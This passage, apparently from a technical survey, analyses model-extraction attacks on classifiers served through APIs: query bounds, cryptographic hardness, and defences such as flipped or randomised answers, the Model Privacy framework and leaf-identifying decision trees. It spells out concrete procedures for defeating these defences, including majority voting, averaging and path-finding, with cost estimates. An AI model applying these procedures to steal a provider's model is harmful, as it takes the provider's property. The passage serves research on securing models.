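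The comparison with the older line search, by Lowd and Meek, is less clear. On a breast-cancer data set, the ellipsoid method reached an error below 10⁻⁴ with 400 queries. The line search had an error of 0.162 after 970 queries according to Chandrasekaran and colleagues' text, or 940 according to their table. On the digits, the line search used 1,879 queries and still had an error of 0.665, an angle of almost 40 degrees. Chandrasekaran and colleagues acknowledge that Lowd and Meek did not design it to minimise geometric error. The results show that it is a poor way to find the direction of the boundary, but not how well it works for a spammer.

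### Curved boundaries

Some classifiers that return only a label have curved boundaries. A kernel support vector machine compares an input with stored examples x₁, …, xₙ and returns the sign of

α₁K(x, x₁) + … + αₙK(x, xₙ) + b.

The function K, called the kernel, measures similarity. With the common radial-basis kernel, similarity fades as the distance between two inputs grows.

Such a classifier is still a halfspace, but in a space whose coordinates are functions of the original features. If there are finitely many coordinates, an attacker can use the methods above, but Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that the learner may choose a point that no actual input produces. For example, if the coordinates are x and x², no input produces (1, 5). With a radial-basis kernel the number of coordinates is infinite, so a query count proportional to d is no longer meaningful.

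For these models, Chandrasekaran and colleagues used a method without a proven bound. The attacker labels some random inputs by querying the target and trains a local copy on them. In each round, the attacker generates a batch of random inputs, queries the target only on the one whose score under the local copy is closest to zero, and retrains. Tramèr and colleagues had earlier used adaptive retraining, which also looks for inputs near the boundary but finds them by line search, using several queries for each. Both attacks need the kernel's settings. Chandrasekaran and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew them, noting that Tramèr and colleagues had shown how to find them by trial and error.

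| Data set | Queries, adaptive retraining | Test accuracy | Queries, newer method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 11,301 | 98.5% | 1,001 | 94.5% |
| Breast cancer | 1,101 | 99.3% | 119 | 96.4% |
| Adult (census) | 10,901 | 97.0% | 48 | 98.2% |
| Diabetes | 901 | 98.5% | 166 | 94.8% |

Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe this as an improvement of 5 to 224 times with comparable accuracy. This overstates the result for three of the four data sets. For example, the error rate rose from 1.5% to 5.5% on the mushroom data and from 0.7% to 3.6% on the breast-cancer data. Some of the saving may come from stopping earlier; the table does not show how many queries adaptive retraining would have needed to reach the same lower accuracy.

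The census result is the most surprising, because 48 labels carry at most 48 bits. By the area argument, an attacker needs at least 70 queries to be sure of finding even a flat boundary in 64 dimensions to within a geometric error of 0.5, or 29 degrees. The copy is unlikely to have located most of the target's boundary. More likely, few test records lay where the copy and target differed.

### Geometric error and real inputs

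The two kinds of error can differ this much because geometric error counts all directions equally, whereas customers' inputs may vary in only a few of them. If w and w\* differ by ε, their scores for an input x differ by at most ε‖x‖. They can therefore give different labels only if

|w\*·x| ≤ ε‖x‖,

which means that the input lies very close to the boundary relative to its own length. How often this happens depends on the data.

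Suppose the target is (0.6, 0.8), and the second feature is zero in every input that customers send, like a corner pixel that is always blank. The copy (1, 0) has a geometric error of 0.89, yet it returns the same label as the target on every customer input.

When features have very different scales, a copy with a small geometric error can still mislabel many inputs. Suppose the first feature is always 10,000, the second lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and the target uses only the second, so that w\* = (0, 1). A copy with weights (0.0001, 1) has a geometric error of 10⁻⁴. Its score is 1 plus the second feature, which is always positive, so it mislabels every input that the target labels negative. An attacker can avoid this by rescaling the features before starting, but must know roughly what real inputs look like to do so.

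The loose connection between the two errors weakens the attacker's guarantee, since 1,512 queries ensure only a small angle. It also weakens the provider's guarantee. If customers' inputs vary in only ten of the 64 directions, and the attacker knows which, the attacker can leave the other weights at zero. The minimum from the area argument for an error of 10⁻⁴ within those ten directions is then 123 queries instead of 842.

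## Functions that provably take many queries to learn

Counting the possible directions of a linear classifier proves only that extracting it takes at least a few cents' worth of queries. Some other model classes provably take an enormous number of queries to learn. In the simplest of these, each function takes n yes-or-no features and returns 1 at a single secret input s and 0 everywhere else, like a password check.

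An attacker may have to try 2ⁿ − 1 inputs to find s, because each answer of 0 rules out only one candidate. If s is random, q queries and a final guess find it with probability at most (q + 1)/2ⁿ. The worst case is 1,048,575 queries with 20 features and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ with 128, which is far more than anyone could make.

The lower bound is correct, but it applies only to finding s. The attacker doesn't need to find s if error is the share of all inputs on which the copy and target differ. A copy that always returns 0 takes no queries and is wrong on one input in 2ⁿ, which is less than one in a million for 20 features.

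Such a copy would fail if customers sent s often. If half their inputs were s, the constant 0 would be wrong half the time, and an attacker with no customer data would still face the full search. Wang and Dughmi (2026) point out in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* that without some access to real inputs, a learner can always miss the ones that matter. But five real inputs would include s with probability 97%, and the attacker would only have to query those five.

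Christiano, Hilton and colleagues use these single-point functions as an example in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) and note that the functions' VC dimension is only 1, the same as for thresholds on a line.

### From log(1/ε) to 1/ε

Intervals on a line can be as easy as thresholds or nearly as hard as single-point functions, depending on the target. Suppose the target returns 1 between two secret endpoints and 0 elsewhere, with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. An attacker can query 1/2, then 1/4 and 3/4, then the odd eighths, and so on until an answer is 1. Two binary searches then find the endpoints. For an error of at most ε = 0.001, the number of queries depends on the width of the interval:

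| Width of the interval | Queries needed, at most |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19 |
| 0.03 | 71 |
| 0.003 | 513 |
| below 0.0009 | 1,023 |

Dasgupta proved that this range, from about log(1/ε) labels to about 1/ε, is unavoidable.

Narrow intervals are hard to learn because each query can rule out so few of them. Suppose the target is picked at random from 999 non-overlapping intervals on the line, each slightly wider than 0.001. A query lands in at most one of them, so an answer of 0 rules out at most one candidate, and no copy is within 0.001 of two candidates. The attacker therefore succeeds with probability at most (q + 1)/999 after q queries, and needs at least 949 queries for 95% confidence. Inventing inputs doesn't help, because every input is a point on the line.

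The 949 queries improve accuracy very little, however. The constant function 0 already has an error of about 0.1001% on each of these targets, and the queries reduce that to 0.1%.

Dasgupta's splitting index, ρ, is a general measure of how quickly queries can separate the remaining candidates. For any collection of pairs of candidates that differ by more than ε, an informative query rules out at least one candidate in at least a fraction ρ of the pairs, whatever the answer. Learning then takes about d/ρ labels, ignoring logarithms, where d is the VC dimension, and at least 1/ρ labels for some targets. The index is at least 1/32 near a wide interval but falls to about ε near the constant 0.

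A learner may also have a good copy long before it can prove that the copy is good. If the target always returns 0, a learner that guesses 0 is right from the start, but it needs about 1/ε labels to rule out a narrow interval where the target returns 1. In *The True Sample Complexity of Active Learning*, Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman distinguish the number of labels needed to find a good copy from the number needed to verify it. They proved that for any class of finite VC dimension and any fixed target, the number needed to find a good copy eventually grows more slowly than 1/ε as ε shrinks.

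For example, the search above finds an interval of width 0.01 to within one part in a million using at most 153 queries, although it needs more than a million in the worst case over all intervals. In the 1/ε lower bound, the hard target can become narrower as ε shrinks, but a provider's model stays the same no matter how accurate a copy the attacker wants. The bound therefore overstates the protection of any particular model.

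### Querying outside the data

Dasgupta's best-known hard case uses linear classifiers in the plane, with all real inputs on a circle. A straight line can cut off any small slice of the circle, for example any one of 1,000 separate slices that each contain a thousandth of the inputs. A pool-based learner has to search these slices much as it would search narrow intervals.

An attacker who can invent inputs avoids the search by querying a circle with the same centre and twice the radius. Any line that touches the original circle cuts off at least a third of the larger one's circumference, so four evenly spaced queries on the larger circle return both labels. Two binary searches of 19 queries each then locate the line accurately enough for an error of 0.001. The attack takes 42 queries instead of about 1,000. If all four answers agree, the line misses the original circle, and a copy that always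 gives that answer is correct on every real input.

Wang and Dughmi proved that this exponential saving is possible for linear classifiers in the plane under any distribution of inputs. Intervals remain hard to learn because they have no equivalent of the larger circle. A lower bound for pool-based learners may therefore not apply to an attacker with an API.

The saving depends on correct answers to queries far from the real data. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) studies linear classifiers with normally distributed inputs, where the rarer label has probability p. It notes that without noise, a learner can find the rare label with a few very distant queries, but even an exponentially small amount of noise can make such queries useless. The learner then needs about min(1/p, 1/ε) queries, plus a number proportional to the number of features, ignoring logarithms. If fraud makes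 up 0.1% of payments, the first term is about 1,000 queries, or ten cents. An attacker who already has one example of fraud could probably skip much of that search.

### Certificates

A certificate for a target is a set of inputs whose labels rule out every other function in the class. The teaching dimension is the largest number of inputs that any target in the class needs for a certificate. The name refers to a teacher who knows the target and chooses the most helpful examples. For thresholds on a grid, two neighbouring inputs with different labels are enough.

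A short certificate can still be hard to find. For a single-point function, the secret input s is a complete certificate, but finding it may take 2ⁿ − 1 queries.

The extended teaching dimension is the number of labels needed to leave at most one candidate, even if the answers come from a function outside the class. If every answer is 0, for example, it takes 2ⁿ − 1 answers to leave a single possible position for s. No attacker can be sure of identifying the target exactly with fewer queries than the extended teaching dimension.

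The measure also gives an upper bound, using a method that Wang and Dughmi credit to Hegedűs. The attacker takes a majority vote of the remaining candidates on every input, then queries a certificate for the resulting function. If all the answers match the vote, at most one candidate is left. If any answer differs, at least half the candidates were wrong on that input, and the attacker discards them. With N candidates, the attack takes at most about log₂N rounds, each using no more queries than the extended teaching dimension.

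*Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) relates several such measures to one another through the star number. This is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains one central function and, for each input, another function that differs from the central one at that input and at none of the others. The star number is 2 for thresholds and infinite for intervals, where the central function is the constant 0. In pool-based learning without noise, about log(1/ε) labels are enough in the worst case if the star number is finite, but some cases need about 1/ε if it is infinite.

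Hanneke and Yang showed that the star number also equals the worst-case value of the disagreement coefficient. For a target h, this coefficient is the largest value of

P(some function within distance r of h disagrees with h) / r

over all r > 0, where distance is the share of inputs on which two functions differ. For a threshold away from the ends of the line, the functions within distance r disagree with it only on a stretch of length 2r, so the coefficient is 2. For the constant 0 among intervals, narrow intervals can lie anywhere, so the probability is 1 for every r and the coefficient is unbounded.

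The coefficient matters for a simple learner that requests an input's label only when the remaining candidates disagree about that label. Balcan and colleagues give an upper bound on the number of labels it requests: the coefficient times d, ignoring logarithmic factors. A large coefficient means this learner may need many labels, but does not rule out a better attack.

No comparable measure is known for attackers who can invent inputs. Wang and Dughmi tried allowing certificates to contain any input, not just those in the pool. The resulting measure is small for linear classifiers and large for intervals, as it should be. But they constructed a class in which two inputs are always enough for a certificate, even though every learner needs a number of queries that grows as a power of 1/ε. They conjecture that fast learning is possible only if a fixed number of queries can halve the remaining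 possibilities.

Working out the best attack can be impractical even with a complete list of candidates. *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (2023) proves that it is NP-hard in general to find a strategy whose number of queries is within a factor of c log N of the optimum, for some constant c, even when every answer is correct. A provider with an unusual model class may therefore be unable in practice to calculate how many queries an attacker needs.

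### When no candidate fits the target

The bounds so far assume that the attacker's class contains the target. If it doesn't, even the best model in the class disagrees with the target on some share ν of inputs, so the attacker can only aim for an error close to ν. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) proves that reaching error ν + ε can take on the order of d·ν²/ε² queries when ν is between 2ε and 1/4.

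The proof starts with d inputs that the class can label in every possible way. One is very common and always has the label 1. The others are rare, and each query to one of them returns a slightly biased coin toss. To reach the required error, the learner must work out the direction of the bias for most of the rare inputs. When ε is much smaller than ν, the bias is about ε/ν, and detecting it takes about ν²/ε² queries per rare input.

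A passive learner needs about d·ν/ε² examples in the same situation, because it wastes most of them on the common input. At ν = 0.05, choosing the inputs reduces this number by a factor of about 20. Hanneke's *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* gives a general method for which the main term in the query count is always smaller than the passive figure by a factor proportional to ν. Earlier general guarantees had an extra factor, such as the disagreement coefficient, that could cancel this reduction.

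Because the bound relies on coin tosses, it does not directly apply to an API that always gives the same answer to the same input, since one query settles that input's label. The argument still works if each coin stands for a large group of inputs that the attacker's model class cannot distinguish, and the target's labels vary within the group without any usable pattern. This might happen if the target used a feature that the attacker's models did not use.

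The guaranteed minimum number of queries is also modest. For d = 65, ν = 5% and ε = 0.05%, the constants in the proof by Beygelzimer and colleagues give a minimum of about 5,300 queries, which would cost 53 cents. For ε = 2.5%, the minimum is only eight queries. The attacker can also switch to a richer class that fits the target better, which reduces ν but usually increases d.

### A key that 138 answers determine

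All these lower bounds hold even for an attacker with unlimited computing time. With cryptographic protection, by contrast, a few answers contain all the information an attacker needs, but nobody can use it in a feasible amount of time.

In 1986, Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed how to build functions with this property, called pseudorandom functions. Their construction uses a generator that stretches a random 128-bit string into 256 bits that no efficient test can distinguish from random bits. At an input x, the function first applies the generator to a secret 128-bit key. It keeps the left half of the result if the first bit of x is 0, or the right half if it is 1, and repeats the step on that half with the next bit of x. The first bit of the final string can serve as the answer. Anyone who could efficiently distinguish the answers from coin tosses could also distinguish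 the generator's output from random bits.

A practical example is a target that encrypts x with AES, a widely used encryption standard, under a secret 128-bit key and returns the first bit of the result. There are 2¹²⁸ possible keys, so an attacker needs at least 128 one-bit answers to be sure of identifying an arbitrary key. If wrong keys match each answer about half the time, the expected number of wrong keys that match all of the first 138 answers is 2¹²⁸/2¹³⁸, or about 0.001. Those 138 answers would cost 1.4 cents at Amazon's old price.

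Finding the key by trying keys one by one would take about 2¹²⁷ attempts on average. A machine that tested a billion billion keys per second would need about five trillion years. No known method is fast enough to make finding the key feasible.

The attacker cannot learn a good approximate copy either. Suppose an efficient learner could query the target and then predict its answers to new inputs with 60% accuracy. The same learner would be only 50% accurate on a truly random function, so running it would distinguish the target from a random function, which we assumed no efficient test can do. Any copy an efficient learner produces is therefore wrong on almost half of all inputs, whereas the constant 0 was a nearly perfect copy of the single-point function.

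The VC dimension does not reflect this difficulty. A class of 2¹²⁸ functions has VC dimension at most 128, no more than that of linear classifiers through the origin with 128 features, which an attacker can copy in minutes. Christiano and colleagues found a similar limitation in detecting backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's output. The VC dimension essentially determines whether detection is possible when computing time is unlimited, but under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method works for all circuits of moderate size.

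Unlike the counting bounds, this protection is conditional. Nobody has proved that AES is secure or that pseudorandom functions exist, and a proof that they exist would settle the P versus NP problem.

Dana Angluin and Michael Kharitonov used cryptography in the 1990s to identify familiar classes for which queries don't help. Assuming, for example, that factoring certain large numbers is hard, they proved that no efficient learner can predict every Boolean formula, even with membership queries. They also proved a result about formulas that consist of ANDs joined by ORs. If sufficiently strong one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, then membership queries don't make these formulas efficiently learnable unless random examples alone are enough. They attach a digital signature to each real example and have the target return 0 whenever the signature is invalid.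 The learner can't forge signatures, so querying inputs it invents doesn't help.

### Secret keys and trained models

Angluin and Kharitonov's worst-case result shows that every efficient learner fails on some Boolean formulas, which may be ones that encode a cryptographic problem. The result for pseudorandom functions is stronger in one respect, because it applies to a randomly chosen key and not just to a few keys. But keyed functions are a tiny and very unusual subset of all formulas. Large neural networks can compute such functions too, so the same reservation applies to hardness proofs for networks.

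A commercial model also differs from an AES key in that a training algorithm found it from labelled examples in a feasible amount of time, whereas the key was generated at random. An attacker with similar inputs can get labels for them from the target and then run the same algorithm. If the provider trained on a million examples, labelling as many would cost the attacker $100 at Amazon's old price.

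This argument has gaps. The attacker may not have realistic inputs, such as medical scans, and may not be able to make an exact copy. Jagielski and Papernot did not get one when they retrained a neural network on its original data. But an attacker who only wants free predictions doesn't need an exact copy, and the provider's success in training its model suggests that the attacker could train one of similar accuracy.

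Training succeeds because answers on some inputs help predict answers on others. A pseudorandom function is designed to prevent this. Changing one bit of the input to AES changes the first bit of the output about half the time. A fraud detector whose output changed that often in response to an irrelevant detail would be useless.

A provider could use a trained model for most inputs and a keyed function for the rest. If the keyed function answered only for inputs that customers never send, a thief could ignore those inputs and still have a useful copy. If it instead answered for 2% of customers' inputs, any efficient copy would disagree with the target on about 1% of all customer inputs, but the target would also mislabel about 1%. The thief's copy could label the inputs that the target gets wrong correctly, and so be more accurate than the target.

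## Classifiers that randomise their answers

A provider can give wrong answers without cryptography by keeping an ordinary classifier and, for each query, returning the wrong label with some probability ρ, the flip rate. Customers also get wrong answers, so the defence makes sense only if the errors hurt a thief much more than they hurt a customer.

### Asking the same question repeatedly

Chandrasekaran and colleagues proved that randomly flipping answers gives little protection if the flip rate is at most ρ < 1/2 for every input and the server makes a new random choice for each query. Suppose a learner reaches error ε with probability at least 1 − δ after q queries when every answer is correct. An attacker can run this learner against the noisy server as follows.

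1. Send each of the learner's queries r times and pass on the label that comes back most often.
2. On average, at least r(1 − ρ) of the r answers are correct, which is more than half. The Chernoff bound limits how far a total of independent coin tosses can stray from its average. It shows that the correct label fails to win with probability at most e^(−r(1−2ρ)²/8).
3. Choose r = 8/(1 − 2ρ)² · ln(q/δ). Each vote then fails with probability at most δ/q, so all q votes are correct with probability at least 1 − δ.
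4. The learner itself fails with probability at most δ, so the whole attack succeeds with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

The attack takes q · r queries, so the noise multiplies the number of queries by 8/(1 − 2ρ)² times a logarithm. For example, the ellipsoid method of Alabdulmohsin and colleagues extracted a 64-feature classifier with 900 queries. With ρ = 0.4 and δ = 0.01, the first factor is 8/0.04 = 200 and the logarithm is ln(90,000), or about 11.4. The attacker would send each query about 2,280 times, for a total of 2.05 million queries. At Amazon's old price, that would cost $205 instead of nine cents. This is only a rough estimate of the increase, because the 900 queries were measured on one classifier and are not a proven value of q.

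The proof also uses a looser bound than necessary in step 2. Using Hoeffding's inequality there instead replaces the 8 with a 2 and reduces the total to about 513,000.

A learner designed for noise does much better. Chandrasekaran and colleagues ran Chen and colleagues' method, which searches one circle of directions at a time, on the same 64-feature data with ρ = 0.4. It reached a geometric error of 10⁻⁴ after 36,546 queries, which cost $3.65. Each answer makes the directions on one side more likely and those on the other less likely, and the next query splits the probability in half again, so the method can move on before any one answer is certain. The attacker must know the flip rate but can estimate it by repeating a single query a few thousand times.

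Little further improvement is possible. An answer flipped with probability 0.4 carries at most 0.029 bits of information, compared with one bit for a reliable answer. Finding a randomly chosen direction in 64 dimensions to within 10⁻⁴ takes about 842 bits, so an attacker who nearly always succeeds needs about 29,000 answers.

| Flip rate | Queries needed by any attacker, about | Queries sufficient by majority vote, about |
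|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,600 | 128,000 |
| 0.25 | 4,500 | 329,000 |
| 0.4 | 29,000 | 2.05 million |
| 0.49 | 2.9 million | 205 million |

The provider can raise the minimum cost to $290, but only with a flip rate of 49%, which makes a single answer almost worthless. If the noise is drawn anew for each query, customers can also repeat their queries and take a majority vote, so the noise effectively raises the price for everybody.

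With more than two classes, even a flip rate above one half may not protect the model. If a ten-class server answers wrongly 60% of the time and spreads its errors evenly, it still returns the correct label 40% of the time and each wrong label less than 7% of the time.

### A new classifier for every answer

The majority vote needs many queries when the flip rate is close to one half. A provider could therefore try to make the flip rate high on the queries attackers send and low on the queries customers send. *Adding Robustness to Support Vector Machines Against Adversarial Reverse Engineering* (Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang, 2014) proposes a defence that has this effect. The provider trains a distribution of linear classifiers, with mean weight vector μ and random scatter around it, such that nearly any classifier drawn from it is accurate. For every query x, the server draws a new weight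 vector w and returns sign(w·x).

Suppose μ has length 1 and the scatter is equal in all directions, with standard deviation σ in each. For an input of length 1 at a distance u from the boundary of μ, the drawn classifier disagrees with μ with probability Φ(−u/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 1/8, this gives:

| Distance from the boundary | Flip rate | Repeats for a reliable vote, about |
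|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.07% | 92 |
| 0.125 | 15.9% | 196 |
| 0.01 | 46.8% | 22,400 |
| 0.001 | 49.7% | 2.2 million |

The last column uses the formula from the proof, with q = 900 and δ = 0.01 as before. A customer whose inputs lie far from the boundary hardly notices the defence, but an active learner gets less reliable answers with each step of its search because it is moving towards the boundary.

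Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested the defence on 15 data sets against active learners. Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that the copies typically had ten times the geometric error of copies made from a fixed classifier, with or without independent noise. They then tried query synthesis, which also failed. They classified each input generated by Chen and colleagues' method with 1,000 drawn classifiers and found average flip rates very close to one half. They concluded that an attacker could not tell which inputs had a rate above one half, where a majority vote would settle on the wrong label. Some rates may have come out above one half by chance, since an estimate from 1,000 draws has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points.

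A much simpler, passive method succeeded. The attacker draws m inputs x₁, …, x_m evenly from all directions, collects their labels y₁, …, y_m, which are +1 or −1, and computes

v = (y₁x₁ + … + y_m x_m)/m.

The direction of v is the copy.

It works because of a symmetry. Each input has a part along μ and a part perpendicular to it. Its mirror image, which has the same part along μ and the opposite perpendicular part, is equally likely to come up and has the same flip rate, so the perpendicular parts of yx cancel in the long run. The part along μ remains because a correct label always makes it positive, and labels are correct more often than not. Errors have little effect because they are most common close to the boundary, where an input has almost no part along μ.

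Chandrasekaran and colleagues proved that the copy has a geometric error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

m = (15π)²/ε² · d · max(1, dσ̂²) · ln(2d/δ),

where σ̂ is the attacker's upper estimate of σ and must be at least 1/√d. For 64 features, σ̂ = 1/8, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this comes to 134 million queries, or $13,400. Their measurements were far lower. An error of about 0.1 took at most 10⁴ queries ($1), and an error of about 0.001 took roughly 10⁷ ($1,000).

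A direct estimate explains most of the difference. The components of v perpendicular to μ shrink in proportion to 1/√m. Comparing them with the component along μ shows that an error of ε takes about 1.57 · (d − 1) · (1 + dσ²)/ε² queries. In the 64-feature example, an error of 0.1 takes 20,000 queries, and the scatter accounts for only half of them. For an error of 0.001, the estimate is 200 million. This is more than Chandrasekaran and colleagues measured, probably because their other data sets had fewer features and the defence may have used less scatter. Their proof assumes equal scatter in all directions. The defence learns the scatter from data and it may be uneven, but the measurements used the real defence.

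The defence does make accurate copies much more expensive. Each extra decimal digit of accuracy multiplies the number of queries by 100, whereas without the defence it takes only a few hundred more. Replacing averaging with another unbiased method would not avoid this growth. Averaging needs only about twice the minimum number of queries given by the Cramér–Rao bound, a standard limit on the precision of unbiased estimates. For small errors in the same example, that minimum is about 97/ε² queries, however the attacker chooses them. A copy with an error of 10⁻⁴ would therefore cost at least about a million dollars, compared with nine cents for the undefended classifier.

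Few thieves would need such accuracy. With σ = 1/8 and 64 features, the classifiers that the server draws to answer customers typically point about 45 degrees away from μ, the provider's average classifier. A two-dollar copy with an error of 0.1 is within 6 degrees of μ.

### How much the provider's classifiers differ

Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, worked out the same trade-off for a provider that switches at random between a few classifiers. Suppose the provider uses one classifier with probability p and another with probability 1 − p, and the two differ on a share Δ of inputs. An attacker with unlimited random examples can copy whichever classifier the provider uses more often and predict the provider's answers with an error of Δ · min(p, 1 − p). If the two differ on 4% of inputs and the provider uses each with equal probability,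 the error is 2%.

The provider can raise this figure only by using classifiers that disagree on more inputs, and two accurate classifiers cannot disagree on many. If both are wrong on at most 1% of inputs, they disagree on at most 2%, so the attacker's error is at most 1%. In experiments on Enron e-mails, Vorobeychik and Li trained two spam filters on separate halves of the features and switched between them. This made the attacker's copies less accurate, but the effect faded as the filters got more training data and disagreed less.

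They also asked how a provider should choose p if it puts a weight β on the attacker's error and 1 − β on its own. If the two classifiers have error rates ε₁ and ε₂, and the second is better, choosing between them with a fair coin is best when βΔ > (1 − β)(ε₁ − ε₂). When the inequality is reversed, the provider should always use the better classifier. An intermediate mixture can be optimal only when the two sides are equal.

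The attacker's remaining error also protects the provider less than it seems. It counts every disagreement with a random answer, so the provider's own classifier would have the same error. The attacker has an exact copy of one of the two classifiers and can use it to answer customers at least as consistently as the provider does.

### Wrong answers that stay the same

An obvious defence against the majority vote is to give the same wrong answer every time a query is repeated. The server can store its answers, or use a secret keyed function of the input to decide whether to flip the label. Learning theorists call such errors persistent. *Efficient Multiple Constraint Acquisition* (2021) contrasts them with Sakakibara's model, in which each repetition of a query is an independent event. *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (2017) also uses the term "permanently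 faulty" for a teacher whose answers never change.

Persistent errors make repetition useless, but an attacker can often get the same information from a different input. For a linear classifier through the origin, x, 2x and 3x all have the same correct label. If the server decides separately for each whether to flip the label, a majority vote among many multiples of x works as well as repeating x would if the errors were not persistent. The provider could stop this by rescaling every input to length 1 before deciding. The attacker could then change the input slightly, by much less than its distance from the boundary. The provider could respond by making one decision for a whole neighbourhood of inputs, but a decision to flip would then give every customer in that neighbourhood a wrong answer.

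Persistent errors have no effect on the averaging attack, because it never sends the same input twice. If the 2014 defence always drew the same classifier for the same input, each new random input would still get its own draw, and the sum v would behave as before.

For some classes, the attacker must choose its queries rather than rely on random inputs alone. A parity function looks at a secret subset of n yes-or-no features and returns 1 if an odd number of them are "yes". Suppose the labels have persistent errors with ρ = 0.4. To test whether a feature is in the subset, the attacker picks a random input, changes only that feature, and checks whether the label changes. This comparison gives the wrong result if exactly one of the two labels is wrong, which happens with probability 2 · 0.4 · 0.6 = 0.48. The attacker therefore repeats it on other random inputs, whose errors are independent,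 and takes the majority result. For 64 features and 99% confidence, about 11,000 comparisons per feature are enough. Since all features can share the same starting inputs, the attack takes about 712,000 queries and costs $71.

A passive learner cannot make these comparisons. It has no known efficient way to find the subset from noisy labels as the number of features grows, and researchers often rely on the assumption that none exists. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) reports that Feldman and Shah used this assumption in 2009 to compare different kinds of faulty teachers. The 2014 defence stopped active learners but failed against a passive one. Noise has the opposite effect with parities, where it stops the known efficient passive learners but not an active one. *Learning using Local Membership Queries* (2012) shows that decision trees can also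 be learned with queries whose errors are persistent.

Persistent errors do protect a model if the attacker runs out of inputs. Suppose a threshold classifier has only 1,000 possible inputs, arranged in order, and ρ = 0.4. After the attacker has queried all 1,000, the position of the threshold typically remains uncertain by about 20 inputs. However, customers can't correct errors by repeating a query and taking the majority answer either, because a customer with a misclassified payment gets the same wrong answer every time.

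### The Model Privacy framework

Coin tosses are a weak form of deception because they cancel out over many answers. Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) argue that a defence should instead choose errors that depend on the queries and on one another. They also propose a way to compare defences, which they call Model Privacy and which uses three measures:

- The privacy level of a defence is the expected error of the attacker's copy, for the best attack in a stated collection and the target in the class on which that attack does worst.
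- The stealing error of an attack is the expected error of its copy, for the worst target and the worst defence in a stated collection.
- The utility loss is the average difference between the undisturbed model's answers and those that customers receive.

Wang and colleagues compare defences only at the same utility loss, because a server that returned pure noise would have an excellent privacy level but be useless to customers. Statisticians similarly compare tests at the same rate of false alarms.

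For linear classifiers that return only labels, they calculated how the privacy level depends on the number of queries n and the utility loss U, which is the share of wrong labels:

| Defence | Order of the privacy level |
|---|---|
| None | 1/n |
| Independent flips, with U below 1/2 | 1/n |
| Shifting the boundary by a constant | U |

Independent flips change the query complexity only by a constant factor, which agrees with the majority-vote result. Shifting the boundary is a better defence because all the resulting errors lie on the same side. More queries make the attacker more confident in the wrong boundary, and the copy's error never falls below order U.

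However, the privacy level compares the copy with the provider's hidden model, while the extraction experiment compares it with the answers the provider sells. By the experiment's standard, the attacker succeeds completely and gets a copy as good as the service. The hidden model, which is better, stays protected because the provider doesn't sell its answers. An attacker with some correctly labelled examples could go further and estimate the shift, a single number.

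Wang and colleagues' strongest result concerns an attacker who fits a polynomial curve and uses a statistical criterion to choose its degree. Their defence, Order Disguise, collects all the queries before answering, then adds a disturbance to the answers in the form of a polynomial of higher degree than the target. The disturbance is small at the queried inputs and large elsewhere, so the attacker selects the higher degree and the copy makes large errors on new inputs. They proved that, under conditions on the inputs and the size of the disturbance, the ratio of privacy level to utility loss can grow without limit. In simulations with the target (2x − 1)², an attacker needed only 20 queries to copy the undefended model. Of the defences tested in these simulations, only Order Disguise had a privacy level that exceeded its utility loss.

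This guarantee covers only attacks that fit polynomials and choose the degree with one family of selection criteria. An attacker who guessed that the target was quadratic could simply fit a quadratic by least squares. The fit would pick up only the part of the disturbance that a quadratic can match, so its average squared error at the queried inputs could not exceed the utility loss. With a few hundred queries and three coefficients, the error on new inputs of the same kind would be about as small. The unlimited ratio therefore depends on the attacker using the disturbed data to choose the degree.

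A similar problem affects their case study, which targeted a hate-speech detector trained on 159,566 Wikipedia comments. Without a defence, 1,000 queries produced a copy with 85% accuracy. A defence called Misleading Shift finds the most common class among a client's queries and raises its score by a constant in every answer. The copies then put almost every comment into that class. But with two classes, adding the constant shifts the log-odds of every answer by the same amount, so an attacker could undo it by moving the copy's cut-off. A few hand-labelled comments would show roughly where to put the cut-off.

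The results for linear classifiers cover a much wider range of learning algorithms, but they assume that attackers and customers both send random inputs from the same distribution, so the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who chooses queries. Against independent flips, for example, the error of Chen and colleagues' method falls exponentially with the number of queries, n, instead of in proportion to 1/n. Parts of the framework also assume that the server sees the whole batch of queries before it answers any of them. Wang and colleagues say that finding the best attacks and defences for queries sent one after another is an open problem.

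One lower bound does hold for every learning algorithm and every choice of queries. It applies when the target's output is a number, the attacker knows only that this output cannot change faster than a certain rate, and independent noise is added to every answer. With ten features and a fixed noise level, halving the squared error takes about 64 times as many queries. Even without noise, it takes 32 times as many if the attacker fixes the queries in advance. Most of the protection therefore comes from how little the attacker knows about the target, and a provider whose model is linear would lose that protection as soon as the attacker guessed that it was linear.

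## Decision trees and the monitoring of queries

A decision tree classifies an input by testing one feature at a time, such as whether income is above $40,000. Each result determines the next test, until the path reaches a leaf, which holds a label. A provider who wants to protect a tree without giving customers wrong answers could monitor each customer's queries and cut off anyone who seems to be copying the model. The monitor would have to detect different queries for different attacks, and the attack that needs the fewest queries depends on what the service returns along with the label.

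### Services that identify the leaf

Tramèr and colleagues copied decision trees with an attack called path-finding, which needs an identifier for the leaf that each input reaches. In their example, the features are an object's colour and its size, which ranges from 0 to 100.

1. The attacker sends a red object of size 50, and the service returns leaf 2.
2. Changing the size to 0 and then to 100 leads to other leaves, so the tree has size thresholds on both sides of 50. Binary search finds them at 40 and 60.
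3. Sending the same object in every other colour shows that only red ones reach leaf 2. The attacker now has the whole rule for this leaf: red, with a size above 40 and at most 60.
4. Each new leaf that came up along the way becomes the next starting point, until there are none left.

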